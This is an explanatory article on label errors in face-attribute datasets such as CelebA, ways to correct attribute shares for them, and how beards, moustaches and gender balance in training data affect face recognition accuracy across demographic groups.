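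Raw agreement overstates how consistently annotators label rare attributes. "Bald" easily passed the 95% mark, with 18 disagreements, and "smiling" failed it, but relative to chance the annotators were more consistent on smiling. After correction for label errors, only about 2% of CelebA faces are bald, so two annotators who each gave that label to a random 2% of images would disagree on only about 39. Half of the faces smile, so random labels for smiling would produce about 500 disagreements.

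A second test used photographs that occur in CelebA more than once. Wu and colleagues searched each person's images for pairs that a face recognition network scored as almost identical, then discarded by hand the pairs that showed slightly different moments. In the remaining 5,068 pairs, both copies should have the same labels. Every attribute had contradictory pairs, from 10 for eyeglasses to 860 for pointy nose. To compare rare and common attributes, the researchers divided the number of contradictory pairs by the number that random labels of the same frequency would give. Smiling had 196 contradictory pairs and "no beard" had 119, but both scored 0.077 on this scale, where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is chance.

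### Errors that run in one direction

Consistent labels can still be wrong. For the 12 attributes that people can label reliably, Wu and colleagues drew at least 500 images with each original value. Two people labelled them afresh and settled their differences. These are some of the results:

| Attribute | "True" labels that were wrong | "False" labels that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bald | 43.4% | 0.41% |
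| Goatee | 57.4% | 0.96% |
| Grey hair | 17.0% | 3.78% |
| Eyeglasses | 3.0% | 0.43% |
| Male | 4.2% | 0.18% |
| No beard | 1.19% | 39.2% |
| Mouth slightly open | 1.6% | 20.86% |

(The paper's abstract swaps the two mouth-open rates.) CelebA's labels exaggerate how many people have the rarer look for "bald", "goatee" and "no beard", where "false" means that the person has a beard. They understate how many people have open mouths.

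If the audited error rates also hold for the duplicate images, about 850 of their 10,136 beard labels are wrong. If these errors were independent, the two copies' labels would disagree in about 780 pairs, but they disagree in only 119. Most of the errors must therefore occur on both copies, which suggests that the original annotators defined beards differently, for example by counting stubble. Wu and colleagues also suspect that short facial hair is a source of ambiguity.

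### Correcting a share

In the duplicate set, 1,920 of the 10,136 labels say that the person has a beard, which is 18.9%. To estimate the true share, keep the 60.8% of those labels that are right and add the 1.19% of "no beard" labels that are wrong:

$$0.189 \times 0.608 + 0.811 \times 0.0119 = 0.125$$

Correcting for label errors reduces the number of apparent beards by a third. The estimate of 12.5% is uncertain by about plus or minus one percentage point because the audit used limited samples.

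This calculation uses error rates among labels of each value. Many studies instead report the labeller's sensitivity, the share of bearded faces that it labels bearded (its true positive rate), and its specificity, the share of beardless faces that it labels beardless. Those numbers require a different correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator from epidemiology, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) review in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. The labelled share consists of correctly labelled positives and wrongly labelled negatives:

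$$p_{\text{labelled}} = \text{sens}\cdot p + (1-\text{spec})(1-p)$$

Solving for the true share p gives

$$p = \frac{p_{\text{labelled}} + \text{spec} - 1}{\text{sens} + \text{spec} - 1}$$

The beard figures above imply a sensitivity of 92.3% and a specificity of 91.5%, which give the same 12.5% when put into the formula. Mixing up the two kinds of error rate can produce an impossible result. Someone who took the audit's 39.2% and 1.19% for the false positive and false negative rates would calculate a beard share of −34%.

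The distinction also matters when a correction is applied to another dataset. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains that the proportion of positive labels that are right depends on how common the attribute is. If the same labeller, with the same sensitivity and specificity, labelled a dataset in which 40% of the people have beards, it would label 42% as bearded, and only 12% of those labels would be wrong. Applying CelebA's 39.2% error rate would wrongly lower the share from 42% to 26%. Sensitivity and specificity transfer better, but only if the new faces are as easy to label as the old ones.

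A weak labeller makes the correction very noisy, because the formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The Massive Attribute Classifier has a balanced accuracy of 53% for "middle-aged", so the divisor is 0.06. The correction would then multiply the sampling error of the labelled share by about 17, even if sensitivity and specificity were known exactly.

Cleaned labels for the mouth-open attribute provide a check on the corrected share. Wu and colleagues relabelled 60,858 images by hand and used classifiers for the rest, accepting their labels where the classifiers agreed and a manual check found an error rate below 5%. The share of open mouths rose from 48.3% to 63.4%, so an attribute that had looked evenly split was imbalanced by almost two to one. Correcting the original share with the audited error rates gives 58.3%, about five points lower. This difference is larger than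 the audit's sampling error. It may come from errors that remain in the cleaned labels, or from the more detailed definition used for the cleaning, which counted lips around a straw or cigarette as open.

Testing a model on labels from the same source does not reveal such errors. Four networks trained and tested on the original mouth-open labels reached about 94% accuracy. On cleaned test labels, networks trained on the original labels reached only 85% to 86%, while networks trained on cleaned labels reached more than 95%. If the original errors were random, no classifier could match more than about 88% of the original labels, so the networks must have learned part of the pattern in the errors. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) reports that these errors correlate with smiling, blur and high cheekbones. They can therefore distort both the measured share of open mouths and the measured association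 between open mouths and smiling.

### A second audit with different answers

Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues had already checked the labels of LFW, CelebA and their own MAAD-Face. For each attribute, three people judged 50 images labelled positive and 50 labelled negative. Besides accuracy and precision, the table shows recall, the share of faces they judged positive that also had a positive label:

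| Dataset | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 72% | 61% | 84% |
| CelebA | 85% | 83% | 89% |
| MAAD-Face | 91% | 87% | 94% |

The averages hide large differences between attributes. In LFW, the evaluators confirmed only one of the 50 "curly hair" labels, and most "attractive man" labels were on women's faces. In CelebA, they confirmed 52% of the "young" labels. In MAAD-Face, they confirmed 44% of the labels for brown eyes and 40% for bags under the eyes.

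MAAD-Face leads in label accuracy partly because it leaves difficult cases undefined. Its "attractive" labels matched the evaluators' judgement on all 100 images, although the two annotators in the CelebA audit disagreed about attractiveness on 377 of 1,000 images.

The recall figures also can't serve as sensitivities in the correction formula, because half of the images checked had positive labels, however rare the attribute was. MAAD-Face has about 9,200 positive labels for "goatee", with a precision of 90% and a recall of 100%. Suppose it also had a million negative goatee labels, of which 1% were wrong. The labels would then miss 10,000 goatees and have a sensitivity of 45%, but a sample of 50 negative labels would have a 60% chance of containing no errors.

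On CelebA, the two audits differ by more than chance would explain. The figures of Terhörst and colleagues imply that 9 of the 50 "no beard = false" labels (18%) were wrong, compared with 39.2% in the later audit. For "goatee", they found 6% of the positive labels wrong, compared with 57.4% in the later audit. The audits also differ in whether positive or negative labels for open mouths were wrong more often. Terhörst and colleagues rejected 12% of the positive labels and 8% of the negative ones. With their error rates, the corrected beard share in the duplicate set would be 15.5%. A corrected share is therefore only as precise as the auditors' definition of the attribute, and neither audit can establish how much stubble counts as a beard.

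### When the labeller treats groups differently

Comparing groups adds another problem. If a labeller has the same sensitivity and specificity for both groups, the labelled gap is the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), as *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) derives for a problem in drug discovery. Such errors shrink a gap but can't create or reverse one, as long as the labeller does better than chance. Errors that differ between groups can do both. In these invented examples, the labeller marks faces as smiling:

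| True share smiling, women / men | Sensitivity / specificity for women | Sensitivity / specificity for men | Labelled share, women / men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 90% / 90% | 90% / 90% | 58% / 42% |
| 50% / 50% | 100% / 100% | 80% / 100% | 50% / 40% |
| 40% / 50% | 100% / 100% | 80% / 100% | 40% / 40% |
| 50% / 50% | 95% / 80% | 80% / 95% | 57.5% / 42.5% |

In the second row, the labeller misses a fifth of the men's smiles, which creates a false gap. In the third row, the same labeller hides a real gap. In the last row, the labeller is 87.5% accurate for both women and men, so comparing its accuracy between them would reveal nothing. Yet the labelled shares are almost the same as in the first row, where the gap is real.

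Edwards and colleagues recommend correcting each group separately, using that group's own sensitivity and specificity. In the last row, this gives 50% for both groups. Using the overall rates of 87.5% for both groups would give 60% and 40%, a wider false gap than before the correction.

Using such labels to balance a dataset can also make it less balanced. Suppose a developer removes images from the last row until half of the women and half of the men have the label "smiling". The true shares, which were equal, would become 44% for women and 56% for men. Similarly, Wang, Liu and Levy (2020) show in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* that requiring parity between groups during training, while ignoring differences in their label errors, can make a classifier both less accurate and less fair.

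CelebA probably has this problem for some attributes. Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, looked through sets of examples and found men labelled "young" who appear older than women labelled "not young". They judged that the labels for attractiveness, pointy noses, receding hairlines and two kinds of eyebrows also depend on gender, but found no such dependence for smiling or open mouths. They did not measure error rates, so their findings can't be used to calculate a correction. A correction would make little sense for "attractive" anyway, because there is no true share of attractive faces to recover. Park and He treat that label as a record of the annotators' judgement. They found that women received it more often overall, but that signs of ageing and masculine features lowered the odds more for women than for men.

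Even random label errors can affect groups unequally. In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) flipped up to 30% of test labels at random while keeping the model fixed. In every dataset, the measured calibration error (the mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) changed more for the smallest group than for the largest. They used tabular and text data, so the size of the effect may differ for faces.

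In *Fairness is in the details*, Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025) built an audit for attribute labels estimated by a classifier. Before comparing women and men, the audit randomly moves images between the two groups and replaces some of the attribute labels, in proportion to the classifier's error rates. It repeats this many times and takes the median result. They applied it to age and skin type in 10,000 generated faces and 1,500 CelebA images. Allowing for label errors changed 88 of 126 results, 84 of them towards finding no imbalance. The method protects against false alarms but does little to reveal gaps that label errors hide. Errors that are equally common in both groups already make the labelled gap too small, and moving images between the groups shrinks it further. Lafargue and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to find no imbalance, and accept it because they worry that too many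 false alarms would discourage people from using the test.

Majority voting can prevent some labelling errors. *Face4FairShifts* (2025) had at least three people label each image and used the majority value. If three annotators each err independently on 10% of images, the majority is wrong on 2.8%. But if all three apply a stricter standard when judging whether women are young, the majority label has the same bias. *DiffInf* (Pal, Wang and Chellappa, 2026) instead keeps doubtful labels and alters the images to match them. This improved its attribute classifiers, but the altered dataset cannot be used to measure how common an attribute was in the original photographs.

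### Facial hair labels that contradict each other

Some errors can be found without another annotator, because two labels on the same image contradict each other. *Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute Learning*, by Wu, Bezold and colleagues, introduces FH37K to study these errors. The dataset has 37,565 images and 22 attributes, which describe the area and length of a beard, moustache, sideburns and baldness, and include values for "information not visible". The annotators worked from written definitions with examples, and a new annotator later agreed with 94% of the labels on 1,000 images.

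Classifiers trained on these consistent labels still contradicted themselves. An impossible prediction combines, for example, "clean-shaven" with "short beard". An incomplete one gives no positive value where exactly one must apply, such as for the area of the beard. Wu and colleagues proposed a loss, LCPLoss, that penalises violations of the rules:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{BCE}} + \lambda\,\lVert \alpha P_{\text{ex}} + \beta(1-P_{\text{d}})\rVert^2$$

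L_BCE is the usual cross-entropy. P_ex is the rate at which the model predicts attributes that exclude each other, and P_d is the rate at which it also predicts an attribute that another one requires. They set λ to 0.5, α to 1 and β to 24. A separate step, label compensation, fills incomplete predictions by choosing the option with the highest score. They counted failures on 603,910 new images:

| Method | Incomplete | Impossible | Images that failed |
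|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 240,761 | 6,001 | 40.9% |
| Cross-entropy, reweighted for rare attributes | 31,512 | 313,044 | 57.1% |
| With LCPLoss | 307,576 | 300 | 51.0% |
| Cross-entropy, compensation in testing | 0 | 11,134 | 1.84% |
| With LCPLoss, compensation in testing | 0 | 6,083 | 1.01% |
| With LCPLoss, compensation in training and testing | 0 | 5,595 | 0.93% |

LCPLoss nearly eliminated impossible predictions, but partly by making the classifier less likely to predict any attribute. Most of the improvement came from compensation, which reduced failures from 40.9% to 1.84% without LCPLoss. With reweighting, a common remedy for share imbalance, the classifier instead predicted rare attributes so often that more than half of its outputs were impossible.

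In *LogicNet*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2023) later trained a second network to recognise contradictory sets of labels and used it to guide the classifier. When contradictions were counted as errors, the classifier's balanced accuracy on FH37K was 71.6%, compared with 38.7% for LCPLoss without compensation. With compensation, LCPLoss scored 81.4% and LogicNet 78.3%.

Consistency is also a weak test of whether labels are right. With LCPLoss and compensation in both training and testing, the classifier still missed about 30% of the positive labels in FH37K's test set. In all of CelebA, *LogicNet* counts 235 images labelled with both a moustache and "no beard", and 139 labelled as bearded women. The audited error rates imply about 850 wrong beard labels in the much smaller duplicate set alone.

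## Beards in face recognition training data

Facial hair is convenient for testing the effects of imbalance because the same man can appear with and without a beard, so a developer can change the share of bearded images without changing the people. When Ozturk and colleagues did this, networks trained on equal numbers of shaven and bearded images recognised men slightly better overall, but the differences in accuracy between facial hairstyles remained.

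### How the experiment varied the share of beards

The men's images come from WebFace42M, a very large collection of faces from the web, and show 5,000 men with 12 clean-shaven and 12 bearded images each. Every training set contains 12 images of each man and the same 60,000 images of 5,000 women, so the sets differ only in which images of the men they include.

They varied the share of beards in two ways:

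- **Between men.** Some men contribute 12 shaven images and the others 12 bearded ones. The number of bearded men goes from 0 to 5,000 in steps of 500.
- **Within each man's images.** Every man contributes the same mix, from 0 to 12 bearded images.

They trained a ResNet-50 network on each set with AdaFace, a loss similar to ArcFace that puts less weight on images whose quality is too poor to identify the face. They repeated the training five times, randomly choosing new men or images each time where the set allowed it.

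The test images come from MORPH, a collection of police photographs taken from the front under controlled lighting. The facial hair classifier described in the previous section sorted them into "shaven" (neither beard nor moustache) and "bearded" (both). The researchers excluded images with stubble, only a beard or only a moustache. This left 30,091 images of African-American men, 83% of them bearded, and 21,075 of Caucasian men, 60% of them bearded. The researchers then computed d-prime separately for shaven pairs, bearded pairs and mixed pairs, in which only one image shows a beard.

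### Balancing raised d-prime without closing the gap

These are the results when the share varied within each man's images. The spread is the highest d-prime in the row minus the lowest.

| Test group | Men's training images | Shaven pairs | Mixed pairs | Bearded pairs | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American | all shaven | 5.17 | 5.29 | 5.75 | 5.40 | 0.58 |
| African-American | half and half | 5.18 | 5.36 | 6.00 | 5.51 | 0.82 |
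| African-American | all bearded | 5.12 | 5.19 | 5.91 | 5.41 | 0.79 |
| Caucasian | all shaven | 5.35 | 4.76 | 5.36 | 5.16 | 0.60 |
| Caucasian | half and half | 5.34 | 5.00 | 5.65 | 5.33 | 0.65 |
| Caucasian | all bearded | 5.16 | 4.52 | 5.50 | 5.06 | 0.98 |

The half-and-half set gave the highest mean for both groups, but its spread was no smaller than the all-shaven set's. Scores from repeated training had standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.08, so the small increase in spread for Caucasian men could be due to chance. The increase for African-American men, from 0.58 to 0.82, is probably real. The balance did not need to be exact, since d-prime was generally highest with anywhere from 30% to 70% bearded images.

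For Caucasian men, mixed pairs were the hardest type, but the gap between them and shaven pairs narrowed from 0.59 to 0.34 when half of the training images showed beards. The overall spread did not shrink because bearded pairs, which were already slightly ahead, gained even more.

Apart from labelling errors, the all-shaven training set contains no bearded men, yet a network trained on it separates bearded pairs of African-American men better than shaven pairs (5.75 against 5.17). Exposure to beards in training can't explain that advantage, so some of the gap must come from the test pairs themselves. In a mixed pair, the beard covers part of the face in one image, which leaves less to compare, and no choice of training images can change that. In a bearded pair, the man's beard may look similar in both photographs and help to identify him, though the experiment did not test this.

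### Why variation within a person trained better networks

At the same overall share of beards, networks trained on men with both looks always did better than networks trained on men with one look each. (The paper's text and the caption of its graph disagree about which line is which, but the text states this result in words.)

This is probably because a beard helps to identify a man in training only if he always has one. Picking one man out of 5,000 takes about 12 yes-or-no answers, and the beard provides one of them in a set where half the men always have beards and the other half never do. When a genuine pair shows the same man with and without a beard, that same feature makes the two images look like different people.

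Greater variety in age, weight and lighting could also explain the improvement, because photographs of a man with and without a beard must come from different occasions. The table gives some evidence against this explanation. Such variety should also help shaven pairs, but they scored almost the same after training on the all-shaven and half-and-half sets, while the other pairs improved. This isn't conclusive, because the half-and-half set contains only half as many shaven images of men, which could have cancelled a gain.

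*UIFace* (2025) makes a similar but more general point about generated faces, attributing poor recognition partly to a lack of variety within each person's images.

### Which group does better depends on the pairs

With the half-and-half set, d-prime is higher for Caucasian men on shaven pairs (5.34 against 5.18) and higher for African-American men on mixed pairs (5.36 against 5.00) and bearded pairs (6.00 against 5.65). The same group scores higher on each type of pair with a network trained on 12 million images. Testing mostly on shaven men would therefore make the network look less accurate for African-American men, while testing mostly on bearded men would make it look less accurate for Caucasian men. Facial hair also affects comparisons between men and women, and *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) identifies hair that covers the face as a major cause of the accuracy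 gap between them.

*Goldilocks Test Sets for Face Verification* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) uses Hadrian, a set of image pairs drawn from MORPH, to test how facial hair affects verification. Each genuine pair shows the same man clean-shaven and with a full beard and moustache, and each impostor pair shows two different men with full beards. Hadrian has 1,500 pairs of each kind for African-American men and the same number for Caucasian men. Five networks trained on MS1MV2, a set of millions of web photographs, correctly classified 96.4% to 97.7% of the African-American pairs but only 86.3% to 87.9% of the Caucasian pairs. The same networks reached 99.8% overall on randomly chosen MORPH pairs, so MORPH's police photographs are not difficult for them in general.

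Hadrian's overall accuracy equals the average of the two groups' accuracies, which means both groups share one threshold. The ten-point gap may therefore reflect both poorer separation and a shift in scores.

Several things could make beards less disruptive for African-American men in MORPH. Ozturk and colleagues found that these men's beards more often cover a small part of the image. The contrast between beard and skin may also matter. In *Facial Hair Area in Face Recognition Across Demographics*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024) painted artificial facial hair onto shaven faces and found that the effect of its position depended on how much its colour differed from the skin's.

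Labelling errors are a third possibility, since the same study reports misclassified facial hair on African-American men. If some pairs labelled "mixed" show the same facial hair in both photographs, mixed pairs will seem easier to match than they are. Time between photographs could have the opposite effect and make beards seem more disruptive. Hadrian excludes genuine pairs taken more than five years apart, but the description of the beard-share experiment includes no such limit, so some of its mixed pairs may be hard to match because the man has aged.

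### Larger training sets

The half-and-half set is small by current standards. Ozturk and colleagues therefore compared it with three web-scraped sets, of about 500,000, 4 million and 12 million images. D-prime rose for all pair types as the sets grew, although Caucasian mixed pairs gained little between 4 and 12 million. The gap widened as well:

| Training images | African-American bearded pairs | Caucasian mixed pairs | Difference |
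|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 million | 11.01 | 7.95 | 3.06 |

A wider gap in d-prime does not mean more errors. If genuine and impostor scores followed normal distributions of equal width, a threshold halfway between their averages would give these error rates:

$$\text{error rate} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d'}{2}\right)$$

Here Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below the given value. With 120,000 training images, the error rates would be 0.13% for the bearded pairs and 0.62% for the mixed pairs, a ratio of nearly five. With 12 million, they would be about 0.000002% and 0.0035%, a ratio of about 1,900. The larger dataset would greatly reduce errors for both kinds of pair, but almost all of the remaining errors would fall on the mixed pairs. Real scores rarely follow a normal curve that far into the tails, so only the direction of the change is reliable.

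This comparison also isn't a controlled experiment, because the larger sets contain different people and may have a different share of bearded faces. The gap remained with more data, but the comparison doesn't show that the extra data caused it to widen.

Results from 2025 confirm that a network can have good average accuracy and still be weak on beards. In a study of generated training sets, Wu and colleagues reported 77.8% accuracy on Hadrian for a network trained on the roughly 500,000 photographs in CASIA-WebFace, and 87.5% for one trained on 4 million photographs. A network trained on 12 million generated faces averaged 94.9% on five standard tests, slightly above the CASIA-WebFace network's 94.8%, but reached only 72.4% on Hadrian.

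### Adding beards or noise to shaven faces

Choosing real photographs limits a developer to men who happen to have both looks. Ozturk and colleagues also tried augmentation, which alters images during training. Starting from the all-shaven set, the procedure works as follows:

1. Pick a bearded donor image at random from 2,500 CASIA-WebFace images in which facial hair covers more than 15% of the pixels.
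2. Mark the donor's facial hair with a segmentation model, a network that classifies every pixel.
3. Locate landmark points on both faces and use them to warp the marked area to fit the shaven face.
4. Replace the pixels in that area, either with the donor's facial hair or with random values.

*Beard Segmentation and Recognition Bias* (Ozturk, Bezold and colleagues, 2023) introduced the segmentation model. On MORPH, the model's markings overlap with a person's by 79% for African-American men and 82% for Caucasian men (shared area divided by combined area). Two people's markings overlap by 78%, so the model agrees with a human annotator about as well as another human does.

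The researchers altered each image with a probability between 0.2 and 1, either for men only or for everyone. The augmented rows below include women. Each cell gives d-prime for shaven, mixed and bearded pairs, in that order:

| Training set | African-American | Caucasian |
|---|---|---|
| All shaven | 5.17 / 5.29 / 5.75 | 5.35 / 4.76 / 5.36 |
| Half and half, real images | 5.18 / 5.36 / 6.00 | 5.34 / 5.00 / 5.65 |
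| Copied beards, probability 0.4 | 5.10 / 5.38 / 5.84 | 5.32 / 4.90 / 5.43 |
| Random pixels, probability 0.4 | 5.31 / 5.43 / 5.93 | 5.38 / 4.96 / 5.51 |
| Random pixels, probability 1 | 5.07 / 5.22 / 5.76 | 5.14 / 4.73 / 5.36 |

Covering the lower face with random pixels at a probability of 0.4 beat the half-and-half set on three of the six pair types, even though the training images contained no real beards. The noise contains no information about the person, so the network has to identify him from the rest of the face. In the other 60% of cases, the whole face is visible, so the network can learn from the mouth and chin too. Scores also improved on shaven pairs, where neither image has a beard, which suggests that relying less on one region helps in general. At a probability of 1, the covered areas are never visible in training, and the benefit disappears. Five of the six scores are no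 higher than with the all-shaven set, and the sixth is only 0.01 higher.

If only men's images have patches of noise, a model could learn a new shortcut by using the patches to identify men. Altering the women's images as well may prevent this. At a probability of 0.4, all six scores were higher when the augmentation included women, but the results were mixed at other probabilities.

The advantage over balancing is modest. The researchers tried 20 settings and trained each only once, so the best of them probably benefited from luck. Its lead on Caucasian shaven pairs is only 0.04.

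A test on CASIA-WebFace gives better evidence about the cause of the gap. The segmentation model found facial hair in 93,273 of 490,623 images. Replacing all the men's facial hair with random pixels changed no d-prime by more than 0.06, and bearded pairs did as well as before (7.16 against 7.10 for African-American men, and 6.82 both times for Caucasian men). So the look of real beards in training seems to matter little. However, the noise still covers the beard area, so this differs from removing bearded men from the dataset.

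The same dataset also shows how much the network relies on the upper lip. Covering only the moustache area in every training image lowered d-prime by 0.43 to 0.62. Covering the beard area as well lowered it by 0.69 to 1.00, so the small moustache area accounts for more than half of the loss.

### Raising the share of moustaches

The painted faces in *Facial Hair Area in Face Recognition Across Demographics* gave a similar result. A moustache covered less than half as many pixels as a chin beard but shifted impostor scores more than twice as much. Wu and colleagues then tested whether more moustaches in training would reduce the difference between pairs with moustaches and pairs with beards. They made three smaller versions, equal in size, of each of two datasets with millions of photographs, MS1MV2 and Glint360K. One version had no moustaches. The other two had a higher share of moustaches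 than the original because the researchers removed half of the images without a visible moustache, either at random or mainly from people who rarely had one.

This is how the difference changed relative to the original sets, averaged over both. Negative numbers are improvements:

| Training version | Caucasian, genuine | Caucasian, impostor | African-American, genuine | African-American, impostor |
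|---|---|---|---|---|
| No moustaches | +6% | −6% | +96% | +793% |
| More moustaches, random removal | −16% | −25% | +69% | −42% |
| More moustaches, removal by person | −18% | −17% | −66% | +151% |

The paper's abstract reports a reduction of over 40%, but only two of the eight results with more moustaches reach that. The reductions for Caucasian men are consistent, at 16% to 25%. The African-American percentages vary widely because the original differences were tiny. In one case, a rise from 0.016 to 0.041 counts as an increase of 161%. The paper's text prints the 793% as 7.93%, but the differences in its results table imply the larger figure. For Caucasian men, the training share seems to affect how differently a network treats moustaches and beards, but most of the difference remains.

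Sunglasses are a more encouraging case. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) used a generative model to raise the share of training images with sunglasses from 0% to 23%. This reduced false identifications when the person in the search photograph wore sunglasses. Adding examples of an attribute can help more when the training data contains almost none, but the reduction alone does not show that accuracy with sunglasses now matches accuracy on uncovered faces.

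### Different thresholds for different pairs

D-prime can mislead an operator who uses one threshold. Bearded pairs often have the highest d-prime, but they can also have the most false matches, because two different men with large beards receive higher similarity scores than two shaven men. In *Beard Segmentation and Recognition Bias*, Ozturk and colleagues set a threshold for one false match per 10,000 impostor pairs, separately for each group of men. They then set one for each pair type and tested both versions on new people. These are the false matches per 10,000 impostor pairs:

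| Test group and threshold | Shaven pairs | Mixed pairs | Bearded pairs | Highest rate divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American, one threshold | 2.55 | 0.33 | 3.61 | 10.8 |
| African-American, one per pair type | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 1.8 |
| Caucasian, one threshold | 1.28 | 0.39 | 10.01 | 25.9 |
| Caucasian, one per pair type | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.21 | 1.3 |

The definition of "bearded" is stricter here and requires facial hair to cover at least 15% of both images. The figures are averages over five random splits of the data, except the ratio of 1.8, which is based on only three splits because the other two had a pair type with no false matches.

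Separate thresholds nearly equalised the false match rates without retraining. They cannot improve how well the network separates mixed pairs, but they lower the similarity score those pairs need to match, which makes it harder to avoid a match by growing or shaving a beard. Unlike thresholds based on ethnicity, thresholds based on facial hair could in principle rely only on what is visible in the two images. In this test, however, the researchers also chose them separately for African-American and Caucasian men, so using them would still require knowing or guessing each man's group.

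## The gender gap in face recognition, before and after balancing

In most tests, face verification is less accurate for women than for men. A common explanation is that the training sets contain too few women. Another possible explanation is the test photographs, since hair, make-up and beards affect pictures of women and men differently, and beards alone can change which group does better.

In *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020) measured the gap with an ArcFace network on four datasets: the African-American and Caucasian parts of MORPH, a set photographed at the University of Notre Dame, and the Asian Faces Dataset (AFD), collected from the web. On all four, women had lower genuine scores and higher impostor scores than men. The two distributions were therefore closer together for women, with a d-prime of 8.7 for African-American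 women and 10.3 for African-American men, and 3.5 for women and 4.5 for men on AFD.

Women's higher impostor scores cause the most harm when everyone shares one threshold. On the three datasets captured under controlled conditions, the threshold that gave men one false match per 100,000 impostor pairs gave women about one per 10,000. NIST's 2019 evaluation also found more false matches among women, consistently across algorithms and datasets. Women also tend to have more false non-matches, but this pattern is less universal, and *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) notes that NIST did not find it in every racial group. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* points out that NIST's report did not address causes.

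### Equal numbers of women and men in training

Only about 27% of the people in MS1MV2, the training set behind that ArcFace network, are women. *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer, 2020) tests whether this imbalance matters. The study trained 42 networks, one for each combination of two source datasets, three loss functions and seven mixes of women and men. Five of the mixes had the same total size, which in MS1MV2 was about 22,500 people and 1.9 million images.

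The best combination was MS1MV2 with a margin loss related to ArcFace. The table gives the true positive rate (%) for men, then women, at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. IJB-B contains celebrity photographs and video frames of very uneven quality.

| Women in training | MORPH Caucasian | MORPH African-American | Notre Dame | IJB-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.91 / 97.71 | 94.79 / 98.35 | 99.56 / 99.92 | 35.37 / 19.44 |
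| 75% | 98.59 / 97.57 | 99.43 / 98.85 | 99.98 / 99.97 | 38.23 / 24.24 |
| 50% | 99.24 / 97.45 | 99.72 / 98.44 | 99.99 / 99.95 | 51.74 / 27.15 |
| 25% | 99.21 / 96.51 | 99.78 / 98.58 | 100 / 99.98 | 43.38 / 22.95 |
| 0% | 99.50 / 94.94 | 99.81 / 97.88 | 100 / 99.86 | 38.79 / 20.39 |

Even when the training set had equal numbers of men and women, the network recognized men more accurately on all four test sets. On Caucasian faces, it missed 2.55% of genuine pairs for women and 0.76% for men. The gap was smallest when women made up 75% of the training set (the paper's abstract incorrectly gives a mostly male set). This smaller gap did not always come with better results for women. On Caucasian faces, moving from 50% to 75% women raised the share of genuine pairs correctly matched by 0.12 points for women and lowered it by 0.65 points for men. On IJB-B, the share fell for both, but by much more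 for men.

Each network was trained only once, so the tiny differences on the Notre Dame set are weak evidence. The rates also appear to be calculated with a separate threshold for each gender, which would hide the difference in false matches between men and women. The mixes differed in age as well as gender, because the women in both source datasets are younger on average than the men.

Two further comparisons show that women and men do not simply compete for the network's capacity. The balanced version of MS1MV2 contains every woman in the all-female set plus an equal number of men. The full dataset then adds another 37,000 men and 3,680 people whose gender a classifier could not settle. These are the shares of women's genuine pairs that the network missed:

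| Training set | MORPH Caucasian | MORPH African-American | IJB-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22,499 women | 2.29% | 1.65% | 80.6% |
| The same women and 22,499 men | 0.91% | 0.41% | 77.7% |
| The full dataset | 0.61% | 0.30% | 74.3% |

Adding images of men to the training set made the network better at recognising women. Part of the first improvement may come from longer training, since the network trained for twice as many steps on the two larger sets. Still, a developer who deletes images of men to reach a 50/50 split could make results worse for women. With a plain softmax loss, which has no margin, however, deleting the surplus images of men raised accuracy for both genders on every test set.

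Label quality may have had a bigger effect than any of this. A model trained on VGGFace2 with the same margin loss accepted only 0.01% of genuine pairs on IJB-B, for both women and men. A model trained with that loss on a subset of MS1MV2, with the same number of people and far fewer images, accepted 41.9% for men and 20.6% for women. Albiero and colleagues suspect that wrong identity labels in VGGFace2 caused the difference.

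### Identification adds a second imbalance

In identification, the make-up of the gallery also affects the result. Cherepanova and colleagues used CelebA photographs and counted how often the closest gallery image showed the right person. When the training set and the gallery each had equal numbers of women and men, women's error rate was 1.50 to 1.64 times men's, depending on the network.

The gender gap in accuracy closed when only about 10% of the people in the training data were men, mainly because accuracy for men fell. With a ResNet-152 network and the ArcFace loss, men's accuracy dropped from 91.3% to 85.6%, while women's changed little, from 86.3% to 86.0%.

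The next table gives women's error rate divided by men's for that network. In the upper half the number of people of each gender varies, in the lower half the number of images per person. (The ratios in the 50% rows are not identical because the set-ups differ in size. The gallery in the first column has twice as many images as in the other two, and the training set in the second column has twice as many as in the others.)

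| Men's share | Only training varies | Only the gallery varies | Both vary together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of people | 0.97 | 3.09 | 1.67 |
| 50% of people | 1.57 | 1.96 | 1.64 |
| 90% of people | 2.70 | 1.20 | 1.46 |
| 20% of images | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| 50% of images | 1.67 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| 80% of images | 3.23 | 4.38 | 6.02 |

Networks rarely confuse a woman with a man, so each woman added to the gallery is a possible wrong answer only when the network is identifying a woman. Women are therefore easier to identify in a gallery with few women, which is why the last column barely changes in the upper half of the table. A developer who randomly splits a dataset of 90% men would measure a ratio of 1.46, although the same training mix gives 2.70 on a balanced gallery. The number of images per person has the opposite effect, because more stored photographs of a woman mean more chances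 that one of them resembles the new picture. For images per person, the training and gallery imbalances therefore reinforce each other.

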